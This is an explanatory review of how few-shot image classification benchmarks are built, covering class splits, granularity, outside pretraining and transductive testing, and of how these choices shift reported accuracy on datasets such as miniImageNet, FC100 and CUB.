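# How benchmark design changes the measured few-shot accuracy of image classifiers on unseen classes

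## How accuracy on unseen classes is measured

Few-shot image classification means recognising new kinds of object in images from a handful of labelled examples of each. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of classes, often from hundreds or thousands of photographs per class, and can only assign images to classes on that list. This approach is of little use where examples are scarce, as with rare diseases or new faults on a production line. Researchers therefore train a network on classes with many labelled images, then test it on classes excluded from training, giving it perhaps one or five labelled images of each. Few-shot accuracy is the share of other images from these new classes that the classifier labels correctly.

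Measured accuracy on unseen classes depends on both the method and the design of the test. The design includes which classes are held out, how similar they are to the training classes and to one another, and what other images the network was trained on beforehand.

### A test from start to finish

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. It starts with a class split, which divides a dataset's classes into groups that don't overlap. Training uses labelled images from the training classes, which many papers call "base classes", and none from the test classes, also called "novel" or "unseen" classes. Later work added a third group, the validation classes, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

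Training on the first group produces a backbone, the network that turns an image into a vector of features, which may hold a few hundred numbers or more than a thousand. If training goes well, images of the same class get similar vectors, and researchers hope this also holds for classes the backbone never trained on.

The test consists of many small classification problems, called tasks here and "episodes" in much of the literature. For each task, a program picks five test classes at random and draws one or five labelled images of each, which form the support set. It then draws more images of the same classes, usually fifteen per class (75 in total), and withholds their labels. These images form the query set, and the classifier has to assign each of them to one of the five classes. A task with N classes and K labelled images of each is called an N-way K-shot task, so one with five classes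 and one labelled image of each is 5-way 1-shot. Random guessing gives an average accuracy of 1/N, which is 20% in a 5-way task and 5% in a 20-way task. The training classes are never among the options, so the score doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a new kind of object for a familiar one, an error that would matter in practice.

In a small example with three classes, owl, teapot and violin, each class has two labelled images, and the backbone reduces every image to two numbers. The owl images are at (1, 4) and (3, 4), the teapots at (8, 1) and (4, 3), and the violins at (5, 6) and (7, 6). A nearest-class-mean classifier averages each pair to get (2, 4) for owl, (6, 2) for teapot and (6, 6) for violin, then assigns each query image to the class with the closest mean. With one query image per class, the squared distances to the class means are as follows.

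| Query image | True class | To owl mean | To teapot mean | To violin mean | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | owl | 2 | 10 | 18 | owl |
| (5, 3) | teapot | 10 | 2 | 10 | teapot |
| (7, 3) | violin | 26 | 2 | 10 | teapot |

Two of the three answers are right, compared with one expected by chance. If only the first labelled image of each class is kept, the teapot class is represented by a single, rather untypical picture at (8, 1). The teapot query at (5, 3) is then closer to the violin at (5, 6), with a squared distance of 9 rather than 13. Accuracy falls to one in three, even though the backbone and query images are the same. This sensitivity to a single odd example is why 1-shot scores are lower than 5-shot scores, and why methods differ most in the 1-shot column.

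Accuracy on a single task is a very noisy measurement, so researchers average over hundreds or thousands of tasks. Using 600 was common in 2017, and papers from 2025 and 2026 use between 600 and 5,000. They report the mean with a 95% confidence interval, whose half-width is 1.96 s/√T for T tasks whose accuracies have standard deviation s. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) reported 49.42% ± 0.78 over 600 1-shot tasks, which implies that s was close to ten percentage points. With that spread, a classifier that averages 49% will quite often score below 40% or above 59% on a single task.

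The interval covers only random variation in which tasks are drawn, for one trained network and one set of test classes, and leaves out anything else that could change if the experiment were repeated. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports a re-run of the 2017 method under the same protocol that scored 1.14 points lower in the 1-shot test and 2.08 points lower in the 5-shot test. The second gap is three times the half-width of the published interval. The explanation offered is that the original random seeds and exact settings are not available. For that reason alone, differences of a point or two between papers deserve little weight.

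### Families of method

The nearest-class-mean rule in the worked example is the one that Snell and colleagues built into ProtoNet, short for prototypical network. Write f for the backbone, S_k for the labelled images of class k, and d for squared Euclidean distance. The mean of each class, and the probability that query image x belongs to class k, are

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i), \qquad p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(f(x),\,c_j)}}.$$

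Training adjusts the backbone on practice tasks drawn from the training classes to raise the probability of the right answer. The practice tasks can be harder than the test tasks. For the 5-way 1-shot test, Snell and colleagues trained on 30-way tasks because they conjectured that telling more classes apart forces finer distinctions. At test time, the backbone stays fixed and only the class means are new.

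A second family of methods adapts the network itself to each new task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, which learns starting weights that improve rapidly with a few gradient steps on the support set. Training minimizes the loss after those steps, so it must differentiate through them. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") is a later simplification that keeps the backbone fixed when adapting to a new task and takes gradient steps only on the last layer.

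The remaining approach, the least specialised, trains an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once and discards its final layer. It then either applies a simple classifier to the features, such as nearest neighbour or nearest class mean, or fine-tunes the network on the support set. Vinyals and colleagues used this approach as their baseline. On 5-way tasks it reached 36.6% with one example per class and 46.0% with five, against 46.6% and 60.0% for the best version of their own method. Fine-tuning raised the baseline's 5-shot accuracy to 52.2% but slightly lowered its 1-shot accuracy, as might be expected when a large network has only five images to learn from. Many current systems combine approaches, with a long pretraining stage followed by practice tasks.

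### The standard datasets

The five datasets that recur in this literature draw on only three collections of photographs and differ mainly in how their classes are divided.

| Dataset | Source of the images | Training / validation / test classes | Rule of division |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | ImageNet | 64 / 16 / 20 | by class, ignoring category |
| tieredImageNet | ImageNet | 351 / 97 / 160 | by broad category |
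| CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-100 | 64 / 16 / 20 | at random |
| FC100 | CIFAR-100 | 60 / 20 / 20 | by superclass |
| CUB | Caltech-UCSD Birds | 100 / 50 / 50 | by species |

Vinyals and colleagues made miniImageNet because experiments on the full ImageNet collection took a lot of engineering in 2016. The smaller dataset has 60,000 images of 84 by 84 pixels, 600 for each of 100 classes, and fits in a computer's memory. They trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Ravi and Larochelle then picked a different set of 100 classes and used 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Later papers adopted that version, so the 2016 scores are not exactly comparable with later ones.

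Both versions of miniImageNet split the classes without regard to how similar they were. In the Ravi and Larochelle split, for example, "pipe organ" is a training class and "electric guitar" a test class, though both are musical instruments, as Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*. To create tieredImageNet, they grouped 608 ImageNet classes into 34 broad categories from ImageNet's own hierarchy, then assigned 20 whole categories to training, 6 to validation and 8 to testing. They dropped any class that belonged to two categories.

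Some test categories are closer to the training categories than others. "Working dog" is a test category, while hounds and terriers are both in training. "Geological formation", also a test category, has no similar category in training. Ren and colleagues deliberately chose test categories with varying degrees of separation, but papers usually report one average over all 160 test classes, which hides this variation.

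FC100 and CIFAR-FS come even closer to a controlled comparison, because both use the photographs in CIFAR-100. That dataset has 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, grouped into 20 superclasses of five classes each. Oreshkin and colleagues made FC100 in 2018 by assigning twelve whole superclasses to training, four to validation and four to testing. Bertinetto and colleagues made CIFAR-FS in 2019 by dividing the classes at random. Methods score far higher on CIFAR-FS than on FC100.

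CUB, by contrast, contains only photographs of birds, so every task drawn from it requires a classifier to tell bird species apart. Its makers collected the 11,788 photographs, which cover 200 species, for research on distinguishing similar species.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

ProtoNet scored 49.42% in the 1-shot test and 68.20% in the 5-shot test on miniImageNet in 2017, using a backbone of four small convolutional blocks. With ResNet-12, a larger network that became a standard choice, the same method reaches 62.29% and 79.46% in *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (Miao, Talavera and colleagues, 2026). The classification rule is the same, and the gain of nearly thirteen points in the 1-shot test comes from a stronger backbone and better training of it. Results can also be older than their publication dates. Zeng (2025) reports 66.92% and 82.47% with a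 ResNet backbone in *Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination*, but did the work five years before posting it, so those figures describe the field of about 2020.

Current scores are much higher. Comparing them requires knowing whether any part of each system learned from data outside the training classes, and whether the method used the unlabelled query images as a group. The table gives accuracy in percent on 5-way tasks, with 1-shot results listed before 5-shot results.

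| Work | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | Outside pretraining | Uses unlabelled queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 77.71 / 90.35 | 80.10 / 91.05 | depth estimator | no |
| Li and colleagues | 81.69 / 88.25 | 83.02 / 91.71 | text encoder, vision-language model | no |
| Rahman and colleagues | 87.55 / 93.21 | 92.58 / 96.31 | backbone trained on ImageNet | yes |
| Qi and colleagues | 98.33 / – | 99.35 / – | none described | yes |

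Miao and colleagues come closest to the original rules, training their backbone from scratch on only the training classes. However, they pair each image with a depth map, which estimates how far away each pixel is. These maps come from Depth Anything V2, a model that other researchers trained on many real and synthetic images. In the 1-shot test on miniImageNet, pretraining on colour images gives 69.12%, and adding depth to the pretraining raises this to 73.85%. The rest of the system adds the remaining four points.

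*DVLA-RL* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, to write a description of each class from its name and support images. The text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, then turns the description into features. Without the descriptions and the module that blends them in, 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet drops from 81.69% to 68.67%. About thirteen points therefore depend on having the class's name and a model trained on text about it, and using that information is a rather different skill from generalising from one picture. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL on the images directly, with no further training, and it scored 82.41% in the 1-shot test, slightly above DVLA-RL.

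The other aid is transductive testing, in which the classifier sees all 75 query images at once, without labels, and can use the way they cluster. In an inductive test, it handles each query image alone. In *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, Rahman, Rohan and colleagues (2026) give each query image a provisional class, recompute the class means with those images included, and then reassign the images. In the owl, teapot and violin task, one such step would add the queries at (5, 3) and (7, 3) to the two labelled teapots and move the teapot mean from (6, 2) to (6, 2.5). Both queries would then be closer to the teapot mean than before, which is correct for the first, a teapot, but wrong for the second, a violin.

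Using the whole query set at once generally raises accuracy substantially. Among the older ResNet-18 results that Rahman and colleagues collect for miniImageNet, SimpleShot, a nearest-class-mean method that scores each query separately, reaches 62.9% in the 1-shot setting and 80.0% in the 5-shot setting. TIM, which uses the whole query set, reaches 73.9% and 85.0%. The gain depends partly on how the tasks are built, since every query image belongs to one of the five classes and each class has exactly fifteen query images. Rahman and colleagues note that real batches may be unbalanced or contain images from other classes. They also do not rank their own miniImageNet score against earlier work, because their backbone was trained on ImageNet, the source of the test classes.

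*MetaLab* (Qi, Liu and Qiu, 2025) reports the highest figures. Its method separates each image into lightness and colour, then links all the support and query images of a task in a pair of graphs and passes information along the edges for up to fifteen rounds, so its scores belong with the transductive ones. The scores are also unusually sensitive to the settings. On miniImageNet, accuracy is 98.33% with 96 hidden channels, 78.32% with 80, and 83.71% with 48. This sensitivity makes the method hard to rank, and neither Miao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues include it in their main comparisons.

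If neither aid is allowed, the strongest rival in the table by Miao and colleagues is SMKD, which learns from colour images of the training classes and reaches 74.28% one-shot and 88.82% five-shot accuracy on miniImageNet. One-shot accuracy on this dataset in 2026 is therefore in the mid-seventies under these strict rules and well above 85% under looser ones.

### What the designer of a benchmark chooses

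The rules about outside data and query images govern what a method may use, while other decisions, such as which classes to hold out, determine the problem itself. Besides miniImageNet, Vinyals and colleagues built two tests from the full ImageNet, each with 118 held-out classes. They chose the classes at random for one test and held out every breed of dog for the other. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, the same baseline, an Inception network with nearest-neighbour matching, scored 87.6% on the random classes and 59.8% on the dog breeds.

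Two things changed between those tests. The network tested on dogs had not been trained on any, so the class split had increased the train-test distance, which is how far the test classes lie from the training classes. Every task also had finer granularity, meaning that its classes were much more alike, because all five were dog breeds. Either change could lower accuracy, and it is impossible to tell from these tests how much of the 28-point drop came from each. Finding out which one matters requires varying the class split and the task granularity separately.

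The number of test classes is another design choice. With twenty test classes, every five-class task draws on the same twenty, so a method that happens to suit a few of them will benefit repeatedly, even though 15,504 different sets of five are possible. The 160 test classes of tieredImageNet allow about 820 million sets.

Benchmarks also differ in what pretraining they allow. *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) keeps the classic setup, in which the training and test classes don't overlap. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) instead tests the pretrained models themselves, across ten datasets. In its results, base-size CLIP beats base-size DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without captions, by 8.5 points on aircraft but loses to it by 20.1 points on fungi.

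## One dataset split at random, by category and by computed distance

Researchers have split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in several ways without changing the photographs, which makes the dataset useful for studying how a class split affects accuracy. In *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, Arnold and Sha (2021) trained the same network of four convolutional blocks on each split. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, ProtoNet reached 72.00% on CIFAR-FS, which divides the classes at random, and 51.16% on FC100, which holds out whole superclasses. Guessing scores 20%, so ProtoNet's margin over chance was two-fifths smaller on the superclass split than on the random split. Arnold and Sha also wrote a program that searches for hard splits by placing the test classes far from the training classes in feature space. ProtoNet scored 50.46% on the program's hard CIFAR-100 split.

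They ran the same comparison on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet with a ResNet-12 backbone. The table gives ProtoNet's 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the images and backbones differ between datasets.

| How the classes are divided | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split that ignores category | 72.00 (CIFAR-FS) | 71.05 | – |
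| New random split | 71.12 | 69.70 | 85.46 |
| By category | 51.16 (FC100) | – | 80.02 |
| Computed, easy | 63.66 | 66.64 | 84.33 |
| Computed, hard | 50.46 | 60.36 | 78.64 |

The two random splits of CIFAR-100 differ by less than a point, so chance in the draw can't explain a gap of 21 points. The category split lowers accuracy much less on tieredImageNet, by about five points. That dataset has many more training classes, and some of its test categories are closely related to them. The images and backbone are also larger, and these results don't show which of these differences matters most.

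Other laboratories had already measured both the low and the high accuracy on CIFAR-100. *TADAM* (Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste, 2018) reported 51.1% for ProtoNet on FC100, and *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) reported 72.0% on CIFAR-FS.

Better networks have raised both scores without closing the gap. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* quotes a result of 83.5% on CIFAR-FS for ProtoNet with a ResNet-12 backbone. The much larger backbone and better training together raised accuracy by about half as many points as the superclass split lowers it. *Slot Attention-based Feature Filtering for Few-Shot Learning* (Ródenas, Aguilar and Radeva, 2025) used a vision transformer and reported 90.26% on CIFAR-FS and 66.22% on FC100, a gap of 24 points that grows to 31 in the 1-shot test. Compared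 with ProtoNet in 2021, this system makes 65% fewer errors on the random split but only 31% fewer on the superclass split.

*Enhancing Few-Shot Classification of Benchmark and Disaster Imagery with ABHFA-Net* (2025) gives the common explanation that FC100 is difficult because its images are small and of poor quality. CIFAR-FS uses the same images, so their size may explain why both datasets are hard, but not why FC100 is so much harder.

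### How Automatic Taskset Generation builds a split

Superclasses exist only if someone has grouped the classes by hand. Arnold and Sha wanted to control difficulty without that work, so their program, Automatic Taskset Generation (ATG), uses only features.

It starts with a network that has trained on every class in the dataset, including those that will become test classes. This network serves only to measure distances, and a new one later trains on the training classes alone. ATG averages the features of all the images in each class i and scales the average to length one, which gives a single vector φ_i per class. It then places two movable points in the feature space, a training centre μ_train and a test centre μ_test. Each centre defines a probability distribution over the M classes, in which nearby classes get more weight:

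$$p_{\text{train}}(y_i)=\frac{e^{-\|\phi_i-\mu_{\text{train}}\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|\phi_j-\mu_{\text{train}}\|^2}},\qquad p_{\text{test}}(y_i)=\frac{e^{-\|\phi_i-\mu_{\text{test}}\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|\phi_j-\mu_{\text{test}}\|^2}}.$$

Gradient descent moves the centres to minimise

$$J=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\tfrac12\big(p_{\text{train}}(y_i)+p_{\text{test}}(y_i)\big)+\lambda\,(D-R)^2.$$

The sum is the clustering part. It grows when a class has low probability under both distributions, so it keeps every class close to at least one centre. D is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they assign their probability to different classes. R is the target divergence, which the experimenter chooses, and the penalty (D − R)² grows as D moves above or below it. Arnold and Sha set λ to 1 and used R = 0.04 for their easy splits and 0.96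 for their hard ones.

The minus signs in the exponents are a correction. The paper prints the softmax of the plain squared distance, which would give the most weight to the classes farthest from each centre, the reverse of clustering. The slip doesn't affect the splits, because every φ_i has length one and therefore

$$\|\phi_i-\mu\|^2 = 1+\|\mu\|^2-2\,\phi_i\cdot\mu .$$

The term 1 + ‖μ‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a weight proportional to exp(2φ_i·μ) with the minus sign and exp(−2φ_i·μ) without it. Replacing μ by −μ turns one into the other, and the centres can move anywhere, so both versions can produce exactly the same probabilities, with only the location of the centres differing.

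Once the centres have settled, ATG ranks the classes by the ratio of p_train to p_test and assigns the top 60% to training. It assigns the other 40% alternately to the test and validation sets, starting with the lowest-ranked class, which goes to the test set. ATG uses this ranking because assigning a class to training whenever p_train exceeded p_test sometimes left only three test classes, too few for a 5-way task.

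The logarithm of the ratio is 2φ_i·(μ_train − μ_test) plus a constant, so ATG ranks the classes by their position along a single line through feature space. In an invented example with two features, pickup truck is at (1, 0), wardrobe at (0.8, 0.6), tulip at (0.6, 0.8), fox at (0, 1) and wolf at (−0.6, 0.8). If the line between the centres points in the direction (2, −1), the classes score 2, 1, 0.4, −1 and −2. Truck, wardrobe and tulip go to training, fox to validation and wolf to the test set. Moving the centres twice as far apart in the same direction doubles every score but leaves the split unchanged.

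### Accuracy as the divergence grows

To check that R controls difficulty, Arnold and Sha generated splits of five datasets at increasing values of R: the three above, EMNIST (62 handwritten characters) and LFW10 (158 famous people with at least ten photographs each). For each split, they trained an ordinary classifier and applied the nearest-class-mean rule to its features. On all five datasets, test accuracy fell as the divergence rose.

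On CIFAR-100, ProtoNet loses 7.5 points between the new random split and R = 0.04, then 13.2 more between R = 0.04 and R = 0.96. The ranking rule may explain the large early drop. At R = 0 the two distributions can coincide, so every class ties and ATG breaks the ties at random. At any R above zero, however small, the centres differ and ATG sorts all the classes along a line, so even the "easy" split takes all its test classes from one end.

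The rule also limits how finely R can control a split. In Arnold and Sha's class lists for miniImageNet, the splits at R = 0.32 and R = 0.96 share 56 of their 60 training classes. They differ mainly in which held-out classes went to validation and which to the test set. R does separate easy splits from hard ones, but the levels in between can give almost the same split. A different approach, which raises the distance by swapping classes between the two sides, avoids this problem.

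The divergence is a weak predictor of accuracy on single tasks. Arnold and Sha took a network trained on ImageNet and drew 100 five-class tasks from each of four specialised collections. The correlation between divergence and accuracy was −0.73 for birds, −0.49 for fungi and −0.43 for both aircraft and flowers. At −0.43, divergence accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy. They conclude that ATG is unsuited to measuring how hard an individual task is, because distance from the training classes does not reflect how difficult the classes in a task are to tell apart.

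### Do methods that adapt their features win on hard splits?

Arnold and Sha built these splits to test a 2020 proposal by Tian and colleagues that a good fixed set of features might be enough for few-shot classification. They argued that fixed features should fail when the training classes provide little information about the test classes, and that methods which adapt the whole network to each task should then perform better.

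Their first evidence is the slope of a straight line fitted to each method's test accuracy against divergence. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls per unit of divergence by 11.53 points for MAML, 12.41 for the ordinary classifier, 12.44 for ANIL and 14.88 for ProtoNet. MAML also has the gentlest slope on miniImageNet, LFW10 and EMNIST, which is the best support for the argument. The differences are modest, though. Based on these slopes, between R = 0.04 and R = 0.96 MAML would lose about three points less than ProtoNet on CIFAR-100 and half a point less on miniImageNet.

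The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy on the hard split of each dataset. Fine-tuning here means five gradient steps on the ordinary classifier's entire network.

| Method | Adapts the backbone | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | LFW10 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | no | 49.27 | 54.42 | 73.24 | 77.86 | 86.54 |
| ProtoNet | no | 50.46 | 60.36 | 78.64 | 85.48 | 89.81 |
| Ordinary classifier | no | 53.02 | 61.86 | 81.90 | 82.26 | 90.96 |
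| MAML | yes | 55.73 | 62.25 | – | 86.36 | 91.92 |
| Fine-tuning | yes | 70.98 | 70.47 | 83.57 | 83.35 | 93.51 |

An adapting method has the highest accuracy in every column, but Arnold and Sha's phrase "dominate on all datasets" is too strong. MAML beats the best method with fixed features by 0.39 points on miniImageNet, 0.88 on LFW10 and 0.96 on EMNIST. Arnold and Sha give no confidence intervals, and with a few hundred test tasks, differences of that size could easily be noise. On LFW10's faces, fine-tuning scores more than two points below ProtoNet.

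The 70.98% for fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 is 18 points above the same method without the five gradient steps. It is also 15 points above MAML, which takes five steps through the whole network too and was trained specifically to benefit from them. The figure even exceeds the ordinary classifier's 68.83% on the random split, CIFAR-FS, so if it is right, five gradient steps undid the entire effect of the hard split. Arnold and Sha's supplement adds only that the table uses a divergence of 0.96, and gives no learning rate or backbone for fine-tuning. Their released training script runs ProtoNet, MAML and ANIL but has no option for fine-tuning. The figure may be right, or it may come from a different backbone or a copying error. The argument shouldn't rest on it until somebody repeats the run.

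Even if the figure is right, testing the claim that adaptation helps more as the classes move apart requires fine-tuning results on easy splits as well as hard ones. Arnold and Sha report fine-tuning only on the hard splits. Comparing MAML with ANIL comes closer to a proper test, because they differ only in whether the backbone adapts. On miniImageNet, MAML leads ANIL by 9.5 points on the random split and by 7.8 on the hard one. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 3.4 points on the random split, 1.4 on FC100 and 6.5 on the computed hard split. Adapting the backbone helps on all five splits, but the size of the gain doesn't match their difficulty very well.

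The 1-shot results on CIFAR-100 go against the claim. MAML's lead over ProtoNet shrinks from 1.7 points on the easy split to 0.3 on the hard one. A method that adapts to new classes has little data to use when it gets only one image per class.

The hard splits produce a clear ranking reversal. ProtoNet beats the ordinary classifier by 3.2 points on CIFAR-FS but loses to it by 2.6 on the hard split. Neither method adapts its backbone, so adaptation can't explain the reversal, which probably comes from how each one trains. Anyone choosing between the two from a single CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2021 would have chosen differently depending on the split.

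### Distance in features and distance in meaning

FC100 and ATG both move the test classes away from the training classes. FC100 does this using human-defined categories, while ATG uses the features of a network, which respond to colour, texture and shape.

Arnold and Sha measured the disagreement on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They built a tree of classes from the average features of each of three pretrained networks, using a clustering method that repeatedly merges the most compatible groups. They then compared these trees with one another and with WordNet, the hand-made dictionary hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes. To compare two trees, they counted the steps between two classes in each tree and averaged the difference over pairs of classes. The three feature trees differ from one another by about 2 steps and from WordNet by about 8.5.

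The feature trees agree partly because all three networks learned from the same labelled photographs and the same clustering method built every tree. Individual cases are more informative. Traffic light and theatre are only three steps apart in the feature trees, apparently because pictures of both contain a lot of red. Orangutan and macaque, two primates that are close in WordNet, are nine steps apart, which Arnold and Sha attribute to differences in the colour and texture of their fur.

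The test set of the hard CIFAR-100 split consists of fifteen animals, three kinds of tree, a rose and a forest, while all the vehicles, furniture and buildings are in training. The supplement gives the classes only as numbers, but AminJun's *CIFAR-100 Human readable ID to class name* lists their names. ATG separated the natural test classes from manufactured things without using the meanings of the class names.

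However, it does not follow the finer categories. Raccoon and fox are test classes, while skunk and possum, from the same superclass, are training classes, as are hamster and rabbit. FC100 rules out that kind of overlap, yet ProtoNet's accuracy on the two splits differs by no more than a percentage point. Anyone who reports a benchmark's train-test distance therefore has to specify which distance they used. *Task Attribute Distance for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) offers another, which compares training and test tasks by the attributes of their classes.

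### A superclass split changes two things at once

Oreshkin and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 by superclass to "minimize the information overlap" between training and testing. They held out aquatic mammals, insects, medium-sized mammals and people for testing. The only animals among the twelve training superclasses are fish and reptiles, so the network trains on no mammals. This greatly increases the distance between the training and test classes.

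The split also makes the test classes more alike. FC100's test classes make up four of CIFAR-100's superclasses. The people superclass, for example, consists of baby, boy, girl, man and woman, in images 32 pixels wide. Because there are only four superclasses, every 5-way task includes at least two classes from the same one. When the five classes are drawn at random from all 100, this happens in about 36% of tasks.

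A 5-way task contains ten pairs of classes. Counting how many of those pairs share a superclass gives a rough idea of granularity.

| Test classes | Superclasses represented | Pairs sharing a superclass, per task | ProtoNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random split (expected values) | 13.6 | 0.40 | 71.12 |
| Computed, easy | 7 | 1.05 | 63.66 |
| Computed, hard | 10 | 0.89 | 50.46 |
| FC100 | 4 | 2.11 | 51.16 |

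FC100 has five times as many of these similar pairs as a random split. To see how much that could matter, suppose a classifier always recognises the right superclass but can only guess among the classes within it. Its accuracy on a task is the number of different superclasses present divided by five, which averages 92% on tasks from a random split and 64.5% on tasks from FC100. The drop is almost 28 points, compared with ProtoNet's real drop of 21, even though this classifier's ability is the same in both tests and distance from the training classes plays no part.

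Real classifiers make mistakes between superclasses and can partly tell a boy from a woman, so the calculation shows only that granularity could account for the whole drop. That is enough to rule out crediting the 21 points to distance alone. Experiments on ImageNet also suggest that granularity affects accuracy. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) took models trained on miniImageNet and tested them on deliberately fine-grained classes, where they scored more than ten points lower than on the original test classes.

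Granularity probably doesn't explain all of the differences in accuracy. Oreshkin and colleagues drew their tasks uniformly from all twenty test classes, so about four in five pairs of classes still come from different superclasses. *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality* (2022) used a measure based on WordNet and found that uniform sampling generally favours tasks whose classes are far apart in meaning. The two computed splits also differ by 13 points in accuracy, although they have similar numbers of same-superclass pairs.

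That last comparison is weaker evidence for an effect of distance than it seems, because the hard split's test classes may also be harder to tell apart. They include eight mammals from four superclasses, among them lion, tiger, wolf and fox, while the easy split's test set has none. Counting superclasses treats a wolf and a fox as unlike, though at 32 pixels they are probably harder to separate than a mountain and a cloud, which share a superclass. ATG takes its test classes from one end of a line, so it was bound to mix distance from the training classes with similarity among the test classes to some degree. Arnold and Sha describe the hardest test set as "farther and tighter" than others.

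Distance and granularity may not be fully separable, even in principle. *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) examined which test classes a network confuses and found that the confusion often came from their closeness to the same training class. For example, the saluki, a dog breed in the training set, provided features for both golden retriever and malamute in the test set. Being close to a training class should have made both breeds easy to classify, but because they shared that class, their features were hard to tell apart. Whether a nearby training class helps or hurts therefore depends on which other classes are in the task. To measure the effect of distance, the test tasks must stay the same while only the training classes change.

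## Changing the training classes while the test classes stay fixed

Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020), in *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*, kept the test classes of miniImageNet and CUB fixed and changed only the backbone's training classes. They drew the replacements from a pool of 6,000 other ImageNet classes. Because the test tasks are equally hard each time, any difference in accuracy comes from the training data.

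### A pool of 6,000 classes

The pool comes from ImageNet-22K, the full collection, which includes the usual 1,000-class ImageNet as a small part. Sbai and colleagues took the 6,000 largest classes outside those 1,000, removed duplicate images and shrank the rest to miniImageNet's 84 by 84 pixels. Each class has between 900 and 2,248 images, and the whole pool has 7.1 million. The pool contains none of miniImageNet's test classes, because miniImageNet takes all its classes from the excluded 1,000.

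To keep CUB's test species out of training, the researchers also searched the pool for the images most similar to each of the 2,953 CUB test images, then deleted every class that these matches belonged to. This removed 296 classes and left 5,704. Their appendix describes the remaining pool as free of bird categories, although a bird class would remain if none of its images were among the matches. They describe no such search for miniImageNet, so the pool may still contain near equivalents of miniImageNet's test classes, such as a broader category or a closely related breed.

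Most of the experiments use a cosine classifier. During training, it scores an image against each class by the cosine of the angle between the image's feature vector and a learned vector for that class. At test time, the backbone f stays fixed, and a new class k, with labelled images S_k, gets the vector

$$w_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x\in S_k}\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

The classifier assigns a query image to the class whose images have the highest average cosine similarity to it. This is close to the nearest-class-mean rule, but it uses angles instead of distances.

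The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent. "Official" means miniImageNet's own 64 training classes or CUB's 100 training species. Each random set has 64 classes from the pool with 600 images per class, the same size as miniImageNet's training set.

| Classifier, backbone | miniImageNet: official | 64 random | Whole pool | CUB: official | 64 random | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
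| Cosine, Wide ResNet | 78.95 | 75.48 | 96.91 | 90.32 | 58.03 | 90.89 |
| ProtoNet, Wide ResNet | 73.64 | 70.26 | 85.14 | 87.84 | 52.51 | 68.62 |
| Matching network, Wide ResNet | 69.19 | 65.45 | 82.12 | 85.08 | 46.32 | 59.90 |
| Cosine, ResNet-18 | 78.29 | 75.14 | 93.36 | 89.99 | 56.64 | 88.32 |
| Cosine, four conv. blocks | 65.99 | 64.05 | 74.56 | 80.71 | 56.44 | 66.81 |

Training on 5,885 photographs of other birds gave 32 points higher accuracy at telling bird species apart than training on 38,400 photographs of miscellaneous things. The cosine classifier with a Wide ResNet could make up the difference by training on the pool, but it needed more than a thousand times as many images as the official set contains. ProtoNet trained on the pool stayed 19 points below its bird-trained score. Its deficit against the cosine classifier on CUB grew from 2.5 points with the official classes to 22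 with the pool, so a comparison of the two methods depends heavily on the training set.

On miniImageNet, training on the whole pool cut the cosine classifier's error rate from 21% to 3%. Some of that improvement may come from classes in the pool that are nearly equivalent to the test classes, since nobody searched for them.

### Why miniImageNet's own training classes beat random ones

The official and random training sets for miniImageNet have the same number of classes and images, yet training on the official one gives 3.5 points higher accuracy. Sbai and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between the benchmark's training and test classes, which come from the same 1,000 ImageNet classes and were split without regard to category. If this explanation is right, miniImageNet measures accuracy on new classes that are somewhat closer to the training data than classes drawn at random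 from the wider ImageNet would be.

The gap is only about twice the reported spread between runs on random classes (±1.53 over three runs). Accuracy is higher with the official classes in every row of the table, by 1.9 to 3.7 points, but the rows may share the same random draws, in which case they are not separate evidence.

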